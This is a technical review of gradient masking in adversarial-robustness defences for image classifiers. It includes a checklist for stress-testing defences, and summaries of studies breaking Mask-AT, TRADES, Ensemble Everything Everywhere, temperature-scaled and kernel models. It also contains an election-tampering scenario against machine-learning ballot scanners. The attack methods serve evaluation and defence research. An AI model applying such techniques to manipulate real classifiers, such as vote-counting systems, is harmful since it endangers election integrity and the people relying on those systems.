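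*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences. It lists adversarial training as one of the exceptions, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images and doesn't generalise to other kinds of perturbation.

### How to examine a smoothing defence

The tests work best when the evaluator runs the quick checks first and the custom attack last, after learning how the defence behaves.

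1. Write down the claim: the distance measure, the limit, and what the attacker knows. Train the same network without the smoothing, and with adversarial training if the defence includes it. Without this baseline, Popovic and colleagues could not have seen that the noise did harm.
2. Look at the logits and the input gradients on ordinary images. Very large logits, or gradients with many exact zeros, suggest a saturated softmax. Divide the logits by a constant and attack again. If accuracy under attack falls, the original attack had missed adversarial examples.
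3. Run PGD with several step sizes, and add steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling. Keep any adversarial example that appears along the way. If FGSM does better than PGD, the search is getting stuck.
4. Change the loss. Compare cross-entropy with the logit gap and DLR, and aim at each wrong class in turn. Large differences between losses usually mean that at least one of them is failing.
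5. Plot accuracy against the limit, up to a limit at which no classifier could work. For l∞ changes to images, 0.5 is enough. The curve must fall all the way to chance or below.
6. Attack without the defended model's gradients. Run Square Attack, an attack that uses only labels, and high-confidence examples from the undefended baseline. If any of them beats the white-box attacks, the gradients are misleading. Failure of the transferred examples proves little, since Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time.
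7. If the defence uses random numbers, average the gradient over more and more draws until the result settles, and test the finished images on fresh draws.
8. Run the whole of AutoAttack with its standard settings, so that others can compare the result with published figures.
9. Design an attack for this defence. Find the quantity that decides the prediction, such as the distance to a class centre, and attack it directly. Check that a higher value of the attack's loss always brings the image closer to a wrong label. If the loss surface is jagged, average the gradient over nearby points.
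10. Count an image as robust only if it has withstood every attack, and do the same for the baseline. If the smoothed network still keeps more accuracy, compare the smallest successful changes on both networks. An increase on the same images, found by attacks that work well on both, is the best available evidence that smoothing has moved the boundary. Only a proof, such as a Lipschitz bound or a certified radius, can rule out a better attack.

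## Smoothing claims under stronger attacks, 2022 to 2026

Gradient masking continued to appear after researchers had published good tests for it. Since 2022, they have found it in a new defence that had done well against AutoAttack, in some runs of a standard training method, and in undefended classifiers. A 2025 paper also reported a large gain in robustness from training at a high temperature, the step that had inflated the logits in defensive distillation.

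### Mask-AT

Several defences from 2019 and 2020 combined adversarial training with heavy label smoothing. They reported much higher robust accuracy than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and also kept more accuracy on clean images. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, suspected that the smoothing was misleading the attacks. To test this, they designed a training method that would produce a false result on purpose, and named it Mask-AT. For a training image x and a limit ε, it works as follows:

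1. Add uniform random noise of up to η · ε to each pixel, where η can be well above 1.
2. Take one FGSM step from there, and clip the result to within ε of x.
3. Train on this image with a smoothed label, which gives 1 − δ to the correct class and shares δ equally among the others.

With ten classes and δ = 0.75, the correct class gets 0.25 and each wrong class about 0.083. The ideal gap between their logits is only ln 3, or about 1.1.

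Naseer and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with η = 6 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was about 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with label smoothing at δ = 0.75, with all other settings unchanged.

The large random start may explain why the training gave so little protection without smoothing. If the FGSM step has length ε, any pixel with noise larger than 2ε in magnitude ends up at the same edge of its allowed range whichever way FGSM moves it. With η = 6, this happens to two thirds of the pixels on average, so the network trains on perturbations close to random noise.

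To expose the masking, the researchers guided PGD with a surrogate, a second model without masking. The attack pushes the defended network's logits for the altered image towards the surrogate's logits for the same image, and away from the defended network's logits for the original. It also uses a cross-entropy loss on the defended network's logits, rescaled to the same overall length as the surrogate's. The gradient passes through both models, so the attack can still find a direction when the defended network's own loss is misleading.

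The table gives the accuracy of larger networks after 100 steps of PGD or 50 steps of the guided attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255. All the networks were trained with a smoothing strength of at least 0.5. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and Feature Scattering and adversarial mixup are two of the defences under suspicion.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, guided | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, guided |
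|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 46.8% | 44.7% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Feature Scattering | 68.6% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial mixup | 70.4% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| Mask-AT | 72.9% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 1.6% |

The first two rows barely change under the guided attack, so heavy smoothing alone did not cause the masking. The other three methods combine smoothing with a single-step attack during training. When Naseer and colleagues replaced the FGSM step in Mask-AT with ten attack steps, most of the masking went away.

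Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiments. Their proof that smoothed labels always shrink the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is the class's probability minus its target, fails when the correct class has a probability of 0.99. The derivative is then −0.01 with an ordinary label and 0.74 with a smoothed target of 0.25. An attacker can also use the ordinary label. On a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.25, this makes the derivative −0.75, which is far from zero. The attacker's trouble must come from the shape of the loss surface, as with the smoothed networks of 2018 to 2020.

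Existing tools would also have revealed the weaknesses of the two published defences. On CIFAR-100, Feature Scattering kept 44.8% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 3.0% with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss from AutoAttack.

### TRADES

TRADES dates from 2019, and many later methods build on it or use it as a baseline. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

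where the maximum covers every allowed change δ. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A ten-step attack looks for the altered image whose class probabilities differ most from the original's, and training then pulls the two sets together. The weight β sets how strongly. Adversarial logit pairing had done much the same with logits, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, investigated whether TRADES had the same weakness.

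They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. Some runs behaved normally and others, which they called unstable, did not. These are the results for one run of each kind:

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD, difference-of-logits ratio | 21.28% | 18.85% |
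| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| All of AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network scored higher on clean images and under PGD, but it was only about half as robust. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled it far more often than any gradient attack. Researchers often save the version of a network that scores highest under PGD during training, as Li and colleagues did here, which tends to select masked networks.

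A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1. The batch size is the number of images in each training step.

| Weight β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

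A lower learning rate also made training more stable. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or 6. These results give little reason to doubt CIFAR-10 figures from networks trained with a large β, but a figure from a single CIFAR-100 run with a small β could be badly wrong.

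To find out when the masking began, Li and colleagues tracked how close PGD came to a peak of the loss. If the attack ends at the image xᵏ, their measure, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC, is

FOSC = max (x′ − xᵏ) · ∇L(xᵏ)

where x′ can be any image within the limit. This is the further rise in loss that a straight-line estimate predicts. Suppose an attack with a limit of 0.03 has raised two pixels by the full 0.03, and the gradient at that point is 2 for the first and −1 for the second. The first pixel is already at the best end of its range. Moving the second from +0.03 to −0.03 should add 0.06 to the loss, so FOSC is 0.06. A high value means that PGD stopped in a poor place.

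In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply within one pass through the training data, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. At the same time, the signs of the gradient began to differ between attack steps. Both changes indicate a jagged loss surface. However, FOSC would not detect the fault in defensive distillation, because FOSC is zero whenever the gradient is zero.

In the run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the gap between accuracy on clean and on altered training images suddenly shrank at the 102nd pass, and in some later passes the network did better on the altered images. In those passes, the training attack was making images easier to classify. The KL term's effect on the weights also spiked suddenly, while the effect of the ordinary loss stayed steady. They concluded that the network had overfitted to the images the training attack produced, and that pulling the two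 sets of probabilities together was a major cause.

Some unstable runs recovered without help, apparently because a difficult batch of images caused an unusually large change to the weights, which moved the network out of the jagged region. The proposed fix imitates this by adding Gaussian noise to the images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of a pass. The noise is added in the first ten of the next pass's roughly 195 batches. The algorithm also does not save any version of the network with a high FOSC.

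The unstable runs averaged 27.63% accuracy under PGD and 12.92% under AutoAttack. With the fix and the same seeds, the averages were 24.50% and 19.99%, almost identical to the regular runs. The fix therefore prevents the failure but doesn't make TRADES more robust than it normally is.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence named Ensemble Everything Everywhere, with a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-tested it. The defence has three parts:

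- It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and gives them all to the network together.
- It attaches a small classifier to several of the network's internal layers, so that each of these layers produces its own logits.
- It combines the logits with a rule named CrossMax instead of averaging them.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that its favourite class scores 0. Then it subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from that class's other scores. The final score of a class is its k-th highest score among the layers, with k = 3 in the released code. Here is a smaller example with three layers, two classes and k = 2:

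| Layer | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat after subtraction | Dog after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 2 | 16 | −14 | 0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 6.7 | | |
| CrossMax | | | 0 | −2 |

The highest score in each class column is already 0, so the second subtraction changes nothing. Averaging the logits would give "dog" because an attacker has pushed layer C very far toward that class. CrossMax still gives "cat" because one layer can't override the other two.

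The same rule removes most of the gradient. The score of 0 for "cat" is a logit minus itself, so small changes to the image leave it at 0. The score of −2 for "dog" depends only on layer A. An attack that follows the gradient of these scores therefore gets no information about layers B and C, and a step that helps the attack in A may hurt it in C.

The original evaluation had looked stronger than most because the defence did well against AutoAttack and its gradients seemed meaningful to people. When an attacker started from a blank image and maximised the score for "cat", with no limit on the change, the result had cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often show the same property. This result suggested that attacks could follow the gradient, at least over long distances.

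Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random noise removed most of the spikes but left a clear local minimum. Averaging over many draws of the noise instead made the broad shape smooth and left only small spikes.

They also ran a test that plants adversarial examples. The tester replaces and retrains the network's last layer so that every image has a differently classified image within the limit. An attack that fails to find one must be too weak, because one is known to exist. The original attack code found the planted example only 60% of the time.

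Their own attack used only known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 100 test images at a limit of 8/255, averaged over ten runs. Each of the three rows before the final one adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
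| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a logit-gap loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a version of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even ordinary PGD with many steps was a more effective attack than AutoAttack. Of the changes that Zhang and colleagues then made to PGD, removing CrossMax from the model used to generate the adversarial images lowered accuracy most on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is strong evidence that CrossMax had been masking gradients. The images still fooled the model with CrossMax, so it had already been vulnerable to them.

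Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their own report. In the first version, the attack ran in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the final images could differ from the originals by ten times the permitted amount. Fort found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the adversarial images and a separate one checks them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

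The corrected accuracy of 11% to 14% is still higher than an undefended network's, though far below what adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues tested the versions that anyone could train from the released code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported slightly higher accuracy for larger models and for a combination with adversarial training, but had not released those models.

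### Training at a high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained ordinary classifiers with their logits divided by a temperature T, then used and attacked them at T = 1. Defensive distillation trains its networks the same way, except that its labels come from a teacher network instead of the dataset. The paper presents the resulting robustness as a new discovery. It cites the 2016 paper in which Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, but not the paper that introduced the defence.

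These are the results for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 for both attacks:

| Training temperature | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At T = 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a transformer, it lowered accuracy from 98.07% to 97.87%.

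The last column shows that the PGD figures are wrong. At T = 100, the Carlini-Wagner attack found adversarial examples that PGD missed for at least 57% of the test images. The remaining 37.32% is also unreliable, because the same Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 19.19% of the images on the ordinary network, where PGD found an adversarial example for every image. The Carlini-Wagner attack's settings were evidently too weak to measure robustness at any temperature.

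Xuan and colleagues argued that attacking at T = 1 leaves the gradients "not attenuated", so the attack reflects the network's true sensitivity. Carlini and Wagner's account of logit scaling in distillation predicts instead that the gradients shrink at T = 1, because logits that grew large while being divided by T saturate the softmax when the division stops.

Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.56% at T = 10 to 91.09% at T = 30, which fits that prediction. As with distilled networks, the gradient rounds to zero once the gap between the two highest logits exceeds about 104. Suppose training brings the correct class to a probability of 0.999 against one rival, which takes a gap of 6.9 after division by T. Before division, the gap is 69 at T = 10 and 207 at T = 30. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which are still usable when the gradient is tiny, as it is at a gap of 69, but not when it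 is zero, as it is at 207.

This is an inference, since the paper doesn't give the average size of the logits. Dividing the logits by the training temperature before the attack would show whether it is correct, but Xuan and colleagues ran every attack at T = 1. They later list small gradients among the reasons for the robustness they measured, which contradicts the claim that nothing had weakened the gradients.

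Their other explanation concerns the attack's direction. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σⱼ≠y pⱼ · ∇zⱼ

They argued that the first term disappears when the correct class has a probability p_y close to 1, so PGD moves towards the other classes but not away from the correct one. According to their measurements, high-temperature training also places an image's features at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, so PGD would move towards all of them at once without reaching any.

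The first half of this argument does not hold in exact arithmetic. Because 1 − p_y is the sum of all the other probabilities, the correct class always has as much weight in the gradient as all the wrong classes together. Its term disappears before the others only because 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 17. The second half may be right, and an attacker can respond by targeting one wrong class at a time.

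Xuan and colleagues concede that their networks don't withstand targeted attacks, but give no figures. They exclude the difference-of-logits-ratio loss and FAB because both aim at a specific wrong class, and they report no results for AutoAttack. The definition of robustness doesn't justify excluding targeted attacks, because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and the attacker can pick the easiest target. A network that fails against targeted attacks is therefore not robust to untargeted ones.

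High temperatures modestly improved accuracy on images that had not been attacked. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose by about one percentage point, and accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur or noise rose from 72.53% at T = 1 to 74.93% at T = 30.

The authors also applied the temperature in adversarial training, but only to the loss on clean images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70. Inflated logits are less likely to explain this gain, because the loss on adversarial images still uses T = 1 and would be very large for any confident mistake. But they again tested only against PGD, so the gain is unconfirmed.

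### Ballot classifiers

Most American voters mark paper ballots by filling in bubbles, and a scanner decides whether each bubble is marked or blank. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied what could happen if the scanners used machine learning for this. They trained six kinds of model on 40-by-50-pixel images in the ordinary way, with no defence. None of the models came from a manufacturer of voting equipment.

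In attacks on a small convolutional network trained on clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 500 marks tested. For a ResNet-20, a deeper network, it was zero for all 500 marks and all 500 blanks. The task is so easy that training made these networks extremely confident. In one case, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the softmax returned probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. The linear classifier in the study had no zero gradients on these images.

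The difference-of-logits-ratio loss was the obvious repair, but its denominator needs the third-highest logit and a ballot classifier has only two. Using the second-highest instead would make the fraction constant, with no gradient at all. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator:

loss = −(z_y − z_other)

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the other class's logit minus that of the correct class's logit, so it does not depend on the softmax. Without a denominator to normalize it, the loss grows with the scale of the logits, but this does not weaken an l∞ attack that uses only the signs of the gradient.

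The table compares Auto-PGD with the two losses. "Marginal marks" are artificial images close to the scanner's threshold between marked and blank. The researchers added them to make the task more realistic.

| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Logit gap | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
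| ResNet-20, with marginal marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with marginal marks | Logit gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small network, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Small network, clear bubbles only | Logit gap | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |

At a limit of 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole picture, yet the cross-entropy attack never fooled the first network. In the third row, accuracy under attack rises as the limit grows. Both results match warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018.

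A network with masked gradients could still be robust. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had zero gradients on every clear bubble the researchers checked, but it withstood the repaired attack almost perfectly at 16/255. A blank oval and a filled one differ greatly, so the boundary can lie far from both. Adding marginal marks to the training data moved the boundary close to ordinary bubbles, and the same design then failed completely at 4/255. The researchers could not have identified the network with the wide input margin from the cross-entropy attack alone.

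Small error rates can change the result of a close election. Mahmood and colleagues considered a two-candidate race with a margin of 2% in which 12% of voters leave the question blank. A dishonest printer adds a faint pattern to the trailing candidate's empty bubble on every ballot, and the scanner misreads 10% of these bubbles as votes. The scanner therefore reports two votes on some ballots marked for the leading candidate. If 30% of those voters submit their ballots anyway, the trailing candidate wins by about 40.7% to 40.3%. A robust accuracy of 90% would not have prevented this. In practice, printing and scanning removed much of the pattern. Attacks too faint to notice still worked well against the linear classifier and one transformer, but poorly or not at all against the other models.

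### Kernel machines and quantized models

A kernel machine scores an input by comparing it with every training example and adding up the similarities, using learned weights. This takes too long for large datasets, so a common shortcut replaces the similarity function with thousands of waves of random frequency. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* and found clear gradient masking only in the shortcut version of the Laplacian kernel. The table shows accuracy on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, for such a model with 50,000 waves.

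| Limit | PGD | SPSA, without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 4/255 | 85.84% | 56.25% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |

Yadav and colleagues traced the problem to the random frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel, these come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extremely high values far more often than the normal distribution used for the Gaussian kernel. A high-frequency wave can have a steep slope even when its height is negligible. Suppose the output margin changes with one pixel x as

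−5x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x)

The wave shifts the margin by at most 0.001, but its slope swings between −10 and 10. The true gradient therefore ranges from −15 to 5 and often has the wrong sign. SPSA estimates the slope by comparing the margin at two points. If they lie 0.001 on either side of x, the estimate is between −6 and −4, so the sign is always right.

PGD was stronger than SPSA, as is normal, against both the models with the Gaussian kernel's random waves and the full kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues judged the full kernel machines more robust than ordinary neural networks and sometimes more robust than adversarially trained ones. On KMNIST at 40/255, one kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%.

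The evidence that those models don't mask gradients is fairly thin. All the attacks used the cross-entropy loss, and SPSA estimated each gradient from only 16 or 32 samples. One Gaussian kernel machine kept 58.86% accuracy under SPSA but only 3.89% under PGD. A black-box attack that weak would reveal severe masking but could easily miss milder masking.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits so that the model fits on a small device, may also mask gradients by accident. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, warn that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a heavily quantized network can seem to resist gradient attacks when it doesn't. They don't measure this effect. The warning applies mainly to networks that round their internal outputs. If only the weights are rounded, the output can still vary smoothly with the input, so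 rounding doesn't force the gradient to zero.

The most natural remedy that Huang and colleagues list is a transfer attack from the full-precision model, because an attacker can often obtain that model. They also suggest averaging over random draws, but this doesn't help by itself if the rounding is the same every time. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which Athalye and colleagues designed for steps such as rounding, fits the problem better.
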